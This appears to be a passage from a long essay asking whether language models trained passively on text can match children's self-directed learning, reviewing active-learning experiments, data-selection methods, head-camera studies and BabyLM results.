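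Suppose a girl forces the red light on 100 times and writes down what the green light does. Her brother can work out from her notebook which light drives the other as well as she can, provided it records that she forced the red light on. Now suppose that green drives red, and that she mixes her 100 trials with the 100 ordinary observations without marking which are which. Her brother will find the green light on in 95 of the 150 cases in which the red light is on, or 63 per cent. This matches neither the 90 per cent he should expect when he merely sees the red light on nor the 50 per cent he should expect when he forces it on.

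He also needs to know how she decided when to act. If she pressed the switch only when she could hear the green light about to come on, her record would falsely suggest that the switch turned it on. Medical records have this problem whenever doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients. A learner that acts for itself has an advantage because it can keep track of what it did and why, although a sequence model can wrongly treat even its own actions as evidence.

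A text corpus contains many interventions that other people carried out and labelled. For example, researchers report that they assigned a treatment at random in a clinical trial, and someone on a repair forum writes that replacing the fuse made the lamp work again. Passive training therefore doesn't by itself limit a language model to learning correlations. A better objection to passive training is that the record is incomplete. People leave out failed attempts, forget to mention why they acted, and seldom run experiments that would be useful only for correcting a model's errors.

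Self-selection lets a learner fit each experiment to what it does not yet know. The benefit varies enormously. Suppose 1,000 variables form a chain, and influence spreads in both directions from a single source. Observation reveals the chain but not the source. A learner that can randomise one variable at a time starts in the middle. If only the right-hand neighbour responds, the source lies to the left, and the learner moves to the middle of that half. This is binary search again, and it takes about ten experiments. A fixed plan has to cover every possible source in advance, which means randomising roughly every second variable, or about 500 experiments. But if many variables can be randomised at once, the fixed plan of binary numbers also needs only ten.

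Fit matters most when the learner must do one thing right before it can try the next. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, compare learners that adapt as they collect data with learners that must fix a rule for acting beforehand. For a single decision the two do about equally well. For a run of $H$ decisions with $A$ options each, in a world with $S$ states, even the best fixed rule needs on the order of

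$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts in the worst case, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall from the best achievable reward. Adaptive collection needs a number that grows only polynomially. Starting from a policy that is already almost as good as the best one does not remove the exponential cost.

A lock with six dials of ten digits each shows how much choosing data can help. If the lock reveals the first wrong digit on each attempt, someone who uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one can open it within 55 attempts. Random dialling takes about a million attempts on average, because nearly every attempt has a wrong digit before the last dial.

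This is the strongest theoretical case against data collected without regard to what the learner has found out so far. Yet even here, someone other than the learner can choose each attempt based on the results of earlier ones. Anyone who reads the record of those 55 attempts knows the combination as well as the person who made them, but a record of opening a different lock is useless.

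## Why does letting a neural network choose its training data so often disappoint?

Unlike a learner doing binary search, a neural network keeps no exact record of what earlier answers have ruled out. Training produces one setting of its parameters, without a list of the others that would fit the data equally well. An algorithm that picks examples for the network therefore has to rely on rough signs of what the network has yet to learn, and researchers have tried several.

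### Four ways to pick an example

Researchers usually train a network on a small labelled set, then use it to score a large pool of unlabelled examples. Someone labels the highest-scoring examples, the researchers retrain the network with the new labels, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out. Most experiments hide the labels of data sets that already have them, so it is easy to check whether choosing by score did better than choosing at random.

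Uncertainty sampling picks the examples on which the network's prediction is least decided. A common measure is the entropy of the prediction,

$$H(x) = -\sum_j P(y_j \mid x)\,\log P(y_j \mid x)$$

where $P(y_j \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to label $y_j$ for example $x$. A film review that the network considers 50 per cent likely to be positive scores 0.69, and one that it considers 99 per cent likely to be positive scores 0.06. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, call this perhaps the most widely used rule.

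A prediction of 50 per cent can mean that the network has seen too few reviews of this sort, or that the review really is ambiguous, in which case its label will teach little. Measuring the disagreement among several models helps to separate these cases. Lowell and colleagues trained a committee of ten models, each on a different random resample of the labelled data, and scored each example by how far the members' predictions were from the average prediction $\bar P$:

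$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_j P_c(y_j \mid x)\,\log\frac{P_c(y_j \mid x)}{\bar P(y_j \mid x)}$$

If all ten members predict a 50 per cent chance that the review is positive, the score is zero. If five predict 100 per cent and five predict zero, the average is the same but the score is 0.69. A method called BALD uses less computation by forming its committee from a single network, with random parts switched off on each pass.

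Diversity selection ignores the predictions and tries to cover the pool. In the core-set version, each example is a point in the network's internal representation, and the aim is a set $S$ that leaves no example far from its nearest chosen one:

$$\min_{S}\;\max_{x}\;\min_{s \in S}\;d(x,s)$$

Finding the best set of training points takes too long when the pool is large. In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020) used the common shortcut of repeatedly adding the point farthest from everything chosen so far.

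In pretraining, selection means skipping some examples to save computing time. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested two rules of this kind. Selective backprop calculates the loss on a large batch and trains mostly on the examples with a high loss. In its simplest form, an example whose loss exceeds 90 per cent of recent losses has a 90 per cent chance of selection. The other rule, RHO loss, which Mindermann and colleagues proposed in 2022, picks the examples with the largest difference

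$$\ell(x;\theta) - \ell(x;\theta_S)$$

between the loss of the model in training and that of a small model already trained on separate data. A page of gibberish has a high loss under both, so it scores close to zero. So does a page that both models predict well. The score is high when the small model predicts the page well and the model in training doesn't yet, which suggests that there is something left to learn from it.

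### Why the choices go wrong

A network trained on very few labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) compared eight selection rules, including random selection, on photographs, with one to ten new labels per class in each round. The uncertainty, committee and core-set rules did no better than random selection, and some did worse.

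Hacohen and colleagues found that more accurate estimates of which images were hard did not help a beginner network choose its training data, because hard examples were the wrong ones to start with. They trained a second network on all of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used it to identify the hard images. A beginner network that learned from those images did even worse than one that used its own unreliable uncertainty estimates.

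Hacohen and colleagues explain this with a model in which the data have an easy region and a hard one. In their numerical example, 80 per cent of the data are easy, and errors in the hard region fall a tenth as fast with each example. Given $m$ examples in all, one more easy example reduces the total error in proportion to $0.8e^{-0.8m}$, and one more hard example reduces it in proportion to $0.02e^{-0.02m}$. These are equal when $m$ is about 4.7. The learner should oversample easy examples when $m is smaller than this and hard ones when it is larger, so a rule that always picks the hardest examples picks the wrong ones at first.

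The TypiClust method groups the unlabelled images into clusters and selects the most typical image in each for labelling. With ten labels chosen this way, a network that also learned from the unlabelled images reached 93.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, an improvement of 39.4 per cent over random selection. The clusters come from a network already trained on the whole pool without labels, so most of the learning is passive, and the ten labels name clusters that already exist.

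Hacohen and colleagues link their result to curriculum learning, the practice of giving a model easy examples before hard ones. The right time to switch depends on the task, and they leave open how to identify it. Anyone who fixes the schedule in advance, as DeepSeek did in progressing from short texts to long ones, has to guess when to switch.

A network learns nothing from some examples, even when it has plenty of labels. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight selection rules with five models on four sets of questions about photographs. One set had 400,000 training questions and more than 3,000 possible answers. The rules gave little or no improvement over random selection, even when the model started with half the pool already labelled.

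To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded how much probability it gave each correct answer during training. For 25 to 30 per cent of the examples, the probability stayed low throughout. Some of these questions required the model to read text in the image, such as "What is the first word on the black car?" Others required outside knowledge or were too vague, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. The selection rules picked a large share of these questions early on, because a model remains uncertain about questions it cannot learn to answer. Diversity rules picked them too, because such questions may also differ from the rest of the pool.

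When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly questions of this sort, the same rules needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less. These results strongly support their diagnosis, but the filtering isn't a usable remedy, because identifying the bad questions required the labels that active learning is supposed to save. The diagnosis also depends on the learner. A model that can read could easily learn from the question about the black car, but no model can know which thing on the shelf the questioner meant.

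The training data a model chooses depends on that model, so it may not suit another. Lowell and colleagues let three kinds of text classifier choose sentences, then trained each classifier on its own choices, on the others' choices and on random sentences. When the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones and a tenth of the pool was labelled, a recurrent network reached 84.1 per cent accuracy when trained on its own choices, 82.9 per cent when trained on random sentences, and 82.7 per cent when trained on the choices of either of the other classifiers.

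Lowell and colleagues give uncertainty-sampling results for four text-classification tasks at two budgets. A classifier did better on data it had chosen itself than on random data in 17 of 24 comparisons, and better on data another classifier had chosen than on random data in 20 of 48. Many of the differences are less than a point, so the counts are only a rough guide. In another task, finding names in text, most of the benefit remained when a model trained on a different model's choices. Still, the classification pattern resembles the yoked experiments with adults, in which watching someone else's tests was less useful than running one's own.

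Letting a network choose its training data also creates a practical problem, because the labelled data often stay in use after the network has been replaced. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) quotes a warning from Burr Settles, who surveyed the field in 2009, that such a data set is "inherently tied to the model that was used to generate it".

### Small gains and high costs

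Many of the reported gains came from comparisons with a badly trained network. Munjal and colleagues report that two earlier papers gave accuracies for random selection that differed by 13 percentage points under identical settings. They repeated each comparison 25 times, with different starting sets and random seeds, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and found no selection rule significantly better than random.

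Ordinary improvements to training made far more difference. Munjal and colleagues added distorted copies of the images and averaged several snapshots of the network's parameters. With these changes, the network reached 86.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 using 20 per cent of the labels, chosen at random. Without them, it reached 82.6 per cent using twice as many labels.

In one test, a network trained on images that a rule had selected for a different network reached 75.7 per cent accuracy, against 74.1 per cent with random images. When only the optimiser was changed, the selected images gave 79.6 per cent and the random images 80.1. Testing only the first optimiser would have made the selection rule look successful.

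In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) tested rules for choosing which CIFAR-10 images to label. Without distorted copies of the training images, every rule beat random selection, the best by 3.2 per cent. With the copies, all the rules came within 0.4 per cent of one another. Using the unlabelled images for training helped more than choosing which to label. A network that did so with 5,000 random labels was nearly as accurate as the active learners were with 20,000 chosen ones.

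Larger data sets leave some room for selection. On ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, Munjal and colleagues used a quarter of the labels and measured 69.1 per cent for random selection and about 69.5 for two selection rules, though they could manage only one run of each. *Active Learning at the ImageNet Scale* (2021) reports that popular methods could not match random selection in every setting, while a new method designed for the purpose could. After a decade of more elaborate rules, none of the newer single-model methods that Gashi, Deng and Elezi (2024) reviewed in *Deep Active Learning* clearly beat plain entropy, and some did worse than random selection.

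Selection during training also has to save more computing time than it uses. Kaddour and colleagues gave each method the same number of hours to pretrain BERT, an early language model with about 120 million parameters. The selective methods used some of that time to calculate losses for examples that the model would never train on. When the researchers repeated the 12-hour comparison without counting this extra time, so that every method made the same number of updates, selective backprop actually took about 1.7 times as long as normal training and RHO loss about 5.3 times as long.

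| Method | Validation loss after 24 hours, selection charged | Validation loss, 12-hour budget, selection free | Score on language tasks, 12-hour budget, selection free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 2.10 | 2.21 | 77.8 |
| Selective backprop | 2.18 | 2.23 | 77.9 |
| RHO loss | 2.16 | 2.19 | 77.2 |

Lower loss and higher task scores are better. The runs that didn't count the compute used for selection are the stronger evidence against the two methods. If that compute were the only problem, both should have beaten the baseline in those runs. Models trained with RHO loss did predict held-out text slightly better, but they did worse on the language tasks. The experiment used small models trained for at most a day on one graphics card, so it leaves open whether the same selection rules would help in a longer run.

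### Tests with pretrained language models

All of these networks were small by present standards, and most began with little knowledge. A model that has already read trillions of tokens might be better at choosing its own training data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in preference tuning with language models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers, and a judge picked the better of two. The selection rule first took the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in quality, as implied by the model itself.

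The rule did not consistently outperform random pairs, even when versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 served as judges, and it added about 20 times as much running time per cycle. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's own answers are already so relevant that any random sample of them is informative. That would make selection redundant because the data are on-policy.

The rule did help one unstable model, Gemma-2B. Training it on random pairs to make it less harmful lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. Training on selected pairs barely changed its accuracy. The differences were much smaller for the more stable models. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, so a better rule or a larger model might give another result.

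Using a model's internal activity to choose data has not helped either. Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) tried this with two 3-billion-parameter models in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, choosing worked examples for the models' prompts. The rank correlations they measured were never stronger than 0.33, and they advise against the method.

Choosing examples does work for testing a model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes using a small model to select which test questions to label when estimating a larger model's error rate. The small model needed no retraining as the labels came in, which saved computation. One data set was an exception because many of its labels were wrong. But estimating an error rate, which is a single number, is much easier than deciding what a model should learn.

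### Where selection works

The most widely used form of selection involves no choice by the learner. Developers of language models train a small classifier to recognise good pages, score every page of a web crawl once and discard those below a threshold. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) traces how these model-based filters grew out of simpler rules for cleaning web text. One well-known product is FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of the large public web corpus FineWeb. Diversity matters as well as quality, since a model would learn little from a corpus of near-identical good pages. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which balancing the two gave better models.

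Selection can also help when developers know which skill they want the model to learn. In experiments in *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), several methods that fine-tuned a language model on 5 per cent of the available examples saved time and gave higher final accuracy than training on all of them. The other 95 per cent contained enough faulty or irrelevant material to make the model worse.

A filter that runs once cannot adjust to what the model has learned since. OPUS instead chooses text at every step of pretraining. For each candidate text, it estimates how much an update on that text would improve the model's predictions on a reference set of documents that resemble the developers' target benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report that, for GPT-2 XL, an older design, OPUS improved accuracy over random selection by an average of 2.2 per cent across ten benchmarks, with an eightfold reduction in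 computation. When they continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on scientific text, half a billion selected tokens gave better results than all 3 billion.

Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, use almost the same measure of usefulness. If $\ell(x;\theta)$ is the loss on a candidate document and $L_V$ the loss on the reference set, one training step on $x$ lowers $L_V$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle P\,\nabla L_V(\theta),\; \nabla \ell(x;\theta)\rangle$$

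Here $\eta$ is the step size, $P$ is the optimiser's rescaling of the step, and each $\nabla$ is a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The expression is large when a step that reduces the loss on the document would also reduce the loss on the reference set. A page of gibberish may have a large gradient, but training on that page will seldom reduce the loss on the reference set.

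Calculating this for every candidate takes a lot of computation. Fan and Jaggi argue that earlier methods put each candidate through the full model, so that scoring a document takes as much computation as training on it. Wang and colleagues say that OPUS needs only 4.7 per cent extra computation because it compresses gradients. That figure is hard to reconcile with Fan and Jaggi's own trial of OPUS. They stopped it at around 100 hours of processor time, when it had processed about 15 billion tokens, less than half of the 33.6 billion on which they trained their own models.

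DAiSy avoids most of the extra computation by scoring only the documents on which the model trains anyway, since training already produces the necessary gradients. It then fits a linear formula to predict these scores from a numerical summary of each document, calculated once beforehand. Developers can apply the formula to up to 64 times as much text as they need and keep the documents with the highest predicted scores. The method adds about 5.6 per cent to the computation. Because DAiSy keeps refitting the formula to the model's latest gradients, the selection can change during training, somewhat like a curriculum that is not set in advance.

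In Fan and Jaggi's tests with models of 124 million and 720 million parameters, DAiSy beat random selection, OPUS and several other methods, and the gains survived later fine-tuning on instructions. But a much simpler rule, which ranks documents by their similarity to the reference set without using the model, did about as well when there were only two or four times as many candidates as documents to be selected. DAiSy did better than this rule with larger pools. Much of the benefit therefore comes from matching the data to the model's intended use, and less of it, at least in modest pools, comes from tracking what the model has learned so far. The main tests also drew the reference set from the training questions of five benchmarks and measured success on those same benchmarks, although Fan and Jaggi ran others with FineWeb-Edu pages as the reference.

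Among other differences between these successes and the failures, uncertainty sampling considers only how uncertain the learner is, while the successful methods also have a standard for what is worth learning: a classifier's rating of page quality, a reference set or a target task. RHO loss uses a small model for a similar purpose, but that model helps identify text that can be learned without showing whether the text is useful. That may be why RHO loss improved the prediction of web pages but not performance on language tasks.

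The pool matters as well. CIFAR-10 is a clean, balanced collection in which nearly every image is relevant, so a random sample is hard to improve on. A web crawl is full of duplicates, advertising and broken text, so avoiding the worst of it is a large gain. Karamcheti and colleagues got their improvement by cleaning the pool. Active learning also has to estimate how useful a label will be before anyone provides it, whereas in pretraining the labels are already available and can be used to calculate how the model would change. Finally, selection has to take little compute. DAiSy achieves this by reusing gradients, and quality filters do so by scoring each page only once.

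### Choosing from a pool and acting on the world

Unlike any of these algorithms, a toddler can produce new observations. When a question-answering model cannot tell what is on the shelf in a photograph, it can obtain the label for that photograph or move on to another. A toddler can walk over to the shelf and take something down, and if she is still puzzled, she can try something else. In theory, too, making up examples can sometimes work far better than picking them from a pool.

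The failures of active learning are weak evidence against self-selected experience in general, because the experiments tested only the choice of the next example and how well it fit what the network already knew. None of them let a network intervene on anything or choose the purpose of its learning.

These results do count against the more limited claim that children learn quickly because they pick whatever they are least sure of. Networks that followed this rule wasted labels on material that was too hard or could not be learned, and the experiments with worms and alien creatures found only small benefits from choosing. Infants do not seem to follow the rule, since they attend most to sequences of intermediate complexity. That preference is closer to RHO loss than to entropy, although infants do not need a second learner to identify which patterns are learnable.

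Her surroundings are also more like a web crawl than like CIFAR-10. Most of what is in view at any moment is familiar, irrelevant or too hard for her, so she may gain more from ignoring it than the image classifiers gained from selection. For a language model, people and small classifiers have already discarded much of this kind of material before training begins, but filtering cannot add pages that nobody has written.

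## Can internet-scale passive data stand in for a child's self-chosen input?

People have written so much, though, that a large enough collection of pages may contain most of what a curious learner would have looked for. A model that reads almost everything may not need to choose what to learn from, as a child must because she can take in so little. How plausible this is depends partly on how much more data the model gets than a child does.

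### Counting words and hours

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, cite estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 20 to 70 million by age ten. Other papers assume more. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) gives 100 million words by about age 12, and Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, give roughly 50 million by age five. For vision, Vong and colleagues assume that a child is awake half the time, which amounts to about 4,400 hours of visual experience a year and 44,000 by age ten.

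A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the larger DeepSeek-V4 model's 33 trillion pretraining tokens are about 25 trillion words, and Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion are about 4.4 trillion. If a ten-year-old has heard 20 to 70 million words, the DeepSeek model was trained on about 350,000 to 1.2 million times as many, and Olmo 3 on about 60,000 to 220,000 times as many. At a symposium reported on by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Laura Schulz compared GPT-4's data and a child's to "the population of Tokyo versus this room". If the room held a hundred people, that ratio is about 140,000 to one.

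These ratios count only words, and the gap looks very different for pictures. OpenAI trained CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on 400 million captioned images. Ten years of waking life contain about 158 million seconds, so a child who took in one picture a second would have seen about 40 per cent as many by the age of ten. Most of hers would show the same few rooms, but they would show the same cup from every side, full and empty, while CLIP's training images showed a different cup each time. She would also have picked the cup up, and neither count includes that experience.

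A word count also gives every word equal weight. When a parent says "cup" as a child reaches for one, that adds one word to the child's total, just as a word in a website's terms of service adds one to a model's. And the model learns things that no ten-year-old knows, such as tax law and organic chemistry. Some of its extra data is needed for this knowledge, so the ratio of its word count to a child's overstates how inefficiently it learns what a child learns.

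### What other people have already tried

Much of the web exists because someone wanted to find something out. For example, a person on a repair forum might choose a question about a fault and replace a fuse to answer it. A model that reads the thread can learn from both the choice of question and the intervention.

One stranger's experiment seldom addresses what a particular learner doesn't know, but among millions of strangers, someone has probably had the same question. The corpus then works like a fixed plan of experiments that covers every possibility in advance, which is wasteful but effective.

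This kind of coverage fails when the possibilities multiply with every step. No corpus could list every combination for a lock with twenty dials, for example. But a model might also learn from descriptions of other locks how to work through the dials one at a time, and then it would not need to have read about this one.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a learner can acquire such a method passively. They built a small artificial world with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and picked the best intervention. A neural network learned only by predicting the expert's recorded actions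 (behaviour cloning) and took no actions of its own during training.

In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in worlds where D was the main influence on E. The network ran the experiments, detected the new link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the best result so far or relying on correlations. The network had to intervene at this stage, because only watching the variables was not enough.

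In a harder version, only five of ten variables mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which five. Even for combinations it had never seen the expert test, the network experimented once on each relevant variable and on none of the others.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, either colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, and the model could change an object's features to find out which one mattered. The prompt contained four worked examples that covered only two of the three features. Chinchilla could also solve games in which the third feature mattered, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had picked the examples that worked best for the first two features, so the result shows what the model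 could do with a carefully prepared prompt.

These experiments refute the claim that a passive learner can never acquire a general method for discovering causes. They are weaker evidence about what a model learns from the web. The small network had an unlimited supply of near-perfect demonstrations and never saw the same episode twice, whereas people on forums experiment haphazardly and report selectively. The causal structures were tiny and had no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues also mention earlier work by Kosoy and others in which behaviour cloning did poorly on a related causal task, and they expect models to develop more robust strategies if they also get some active training.

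GPT-5's success with the blicket detector is newer evidence of the same ability, but OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5, so we can't tell how much of the ability came from passive training. Chinchilla did less, but it was trained only passively. Testing the base version of a current model on the detector would separate the effects of passive training from those of reinforcement learning.

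### Through a child's camera

Researchers can also train a model on video from a small camera fixed to one child's head, which captures the results of that child's choices instead of those of millions of strangers. The recording follows the child's attention fairly closely. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which 80 per cent of infants' and children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the image.

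Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1 per cent of the child's waking life in that period. Their model has one network that turns a video frame into a list of numbers $v$ and another that does the same for an utterance, giving $u$. For a batch of $N$ frames, each with the words that someone spoke at that moment, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

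together with the same expression with the roles of frames and utterances exchanged. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the model favours the best match. In effect, the model learns to guess which of the $N$ utterances went with each frame. Nobody tells it which object a word refers to.

In the test, the model was given a word, such as "ball", and had to pick the matching frame out of four from the same child's videos. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time on 22 common concepts, against 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, scored only 66.7 per cent. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the training data so that words and frames no longer matched, their model's accuracy fell to 26.7 per cent.

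The model did much worse with unfamiliar pictures. It scored 34.7 per cent on 64 kinds of object photographed against a white background, compared with CLIP's 99.4. It had learned to recognise the child's own ball at home much better than balls in general.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the study with about 500 hours of video from three children, including the first. They trained separate models for each child and tested them on 41 kinds of object and place. The best models for the three children scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The parents of the child whose model scored lowest often talked to each other about things that weren't in view. With about 3.5 times as much data from the first child as in the original study, accuracy on the 22 concepts rose only to 63.2 per cent, though CLIP's score suggests that the test left little room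 for improvement.

A larger project gave a more discouraging result. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on BabyView, which contains 863 hours of head-camera video from 31 young children. They also trained both kinds on three other data sets with similar numbers of pictures and utterances. To measure how well words and pictures matched, they compared each utterance's fit to the picture at that moment with its fit to a random picture. The score runs from 0, if the two fits were indistinguishable, to 1, if they were completely different.

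| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Accuracy, CLIP+ design | Accuracy, LLaVA design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras (BabyView) | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras (Ego4D) | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Guessing gives 50 per cent on this test, so the models trained on footage from the children's cameras showed almost no learning on it. Models trained on web-scale data scored between 79 and 93 per cent. Lin and colleagues set a harder test than the earlier studies did, so the results don't conflict. Their test includes rare words and grammar as well as common nouns, and it uses realistic and cartoon pictures instead of frames from the children's own videos. Vong's model also did poorly when the pictures changed.

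The comparison with captions suggests why the head-camera data are hard to learn from. Lin and colleagues retrained the CLIP+ design after randomly reassigning three-quarters of the captions, and it still scored 61.2 per cent, well above its score on either kind of head-camera video. When a parent says "we'll see Grandma after your nap" while the child looks at a spoon, the model gets a misleading pair, and such moments are far more common than useful ones. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) examines the same problem using 325 hours of speech from 19 families in BabyView.

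Lin and colleagues find this paradoxical because infants learn from similar input. But 863 hours is only about 72 days of waking life, and it comes from 31 homes. Infants begin to connect words with things at six to nine months, when they have been awake for perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 hours. The comparison with captioned photographs shows that current methods depend on well-matched data, but not that a child would have learned more from the same 863 hours.

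The model learns from recordings that reflect the child's choices, but it makes none of its own. Vong's model learned to associate "hand" with sand because the adults in the recordings mostly talked about hands when the child was playing in sand. A child with the same confusion can hold up a hand and see what her mother calls it. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions and attention helped the model indirectly, by producing useful views, but that the model could not get other benefits of active learning.

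One such benefit may be knowing which moments to learn from. A child who hears a new word can follow the speaker's gaze, or ignore the word if it is obviously about something else. Lin and colleagues suggest giving models similar social cues and tying language to actions and their effects. Both remedies are plausible, but experiments so far have tested only how well the words match the pictures.

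### Ten million words and a hundred million

Cameras have captured only a small part of any child's life, but researchers can match the number of words a child hears. The BabyLM challenge, a competition held since 2023, aims to do this by having teams train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The smaller amount corresponds to a child's first two to five years, according to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025). By Vong's estimates, 100 million words is more than a ten-year-old has heard.

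The main test of grammar, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The best scores Bazin and colleagues report are 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, compared with about 90 per cent for individual people. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual track that the challenge added in 2026 for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the track's best English score on 6 May was 80.75 per cent.

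Models can learn some subtle grammatical rules from 100 million words of text. English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting", although nobody teaches them the difference. A child might learn it by trying the wrong sentence and getting a puzzled look. In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) trained a model on a corpus of that size and compared its judgements of such verbs with those of English speakers. The correlation was 0.9. By changing the corpus and retraining the model, they found that it relied on both how rarely a verb appeared in the passive voice and the kind of meaning the verb had. The model could therefore learn which sentences people avoid without trying them out and getting a reaction.

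Models trained at this scale still don't learn some other rules. English speakers turn "The boy who is singing is hungry" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 50 million words hardly do better than chance on question formation, and that more data within this range doesn't help. They conclude that models still need more text than humans get to produce consistently good grammar.

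Knowledge of the world suffers even more. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some of the small models rivalled a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, a test of grammar. On EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge, scores stayed below 60 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent. This makes sense, since nearly every sentence provides evidence about grammar, while any given fact about the world comes up rarely and is often left unstated.

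Small models also learn poorly from their prompts. The organisers wanted to test the models by prompting alone but dropped the idea because 100 million words were too few for robust learning from prompts. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the internal mechanism behind this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard. Chinchilla relied on the same ability when it used the results of its own experiments. A language model therefore seems to need a great deal of passive reading before it can make much use of evidence it has chosen itself, whereas children experiment from infancy.

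Small models might do better if their training data were more like a child's, or if they had more influence over it, but the evidence so far is mixed. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Arranging the text from simple to complex by hand hasn't consistently helped either. Using the model's own predictions to guide training has helped more. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track focused training on the words that were hardest for the model to predict. It averaged 58.3, compared with 57.3 for the best model the organisers had trained for comparison.

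In 2025 the organisers also let models learn through interaction. In their own version, a small GPT-2 model continued a passage and a larger model, Llama 3.1, corrected the continuation. The small model learned from the correction and from how it differed from the original continuation. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining. The best interactive model averaged 37.6 across all tasks, compared with 43.5 for the best model trained without interaction.

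But most of this gap seems to come from the design of the models. The organisers' interactive version of GPT-2 averaged 37.3, only slightly more than the 36.2 of an ordinary GPT-2 that only read. The interactive model did a little worse on language tasks and a little better on tests of how closely it resembled human learners.

BabyLM models are also poor stand-ins for children. They read the same text up to ten times, get it already divided into words, and see none of the things it describes. Their failures could come from any of these differences, or from lacking what evolution gives an infant, so we can't conclude that the models fail because they don't choose their input.

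### Where more text stops helping

Scale can compensate for passive learning if the aim is only to match a child's competence with language. Current models did that long ago, and they know far more than a child does. But nobody has matched that competence using only as much data as a child gets. A developer with trillions of tokens may not care about learning from so little data, but it matters wherever text is scarce.

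Rare knowledge need not be a major problem for a model trained on a fixed corpus, as long as people have written it down. If a fact comes up once in every billion words, the DeepSeek model's training data will contain it about 25,000 times, while a child who has heard 70 million words has only a 7 per cent chance of having come across it. The child's advantage is that she can ask about the fact if she becomes curious, and may learn it in a minute without having to hear a billion words.

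A fact that appears on only one or two pages is harder for a passive learner to pick up. Vong and colleagues estimate that their model needed between ten and a hundred natural examples to learn many of its words. A child who wants another example can often produce one, by dropping the spoon again or pointing at a second dog. A model trained on a fixed corpus gets another example only if the corpus includes another page on the subject.

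A corpus also lacks anything that nobody has recorded, such as which key opens a particular shed, why a certain factory's machine jams on humid days, or how an untried experiment will turn out. Lampinen's experiments suggest that a model can learn how to investigate such things by reading, but a person or the model still has to do the investigating, and more text of the existing kind cannot replace that step.

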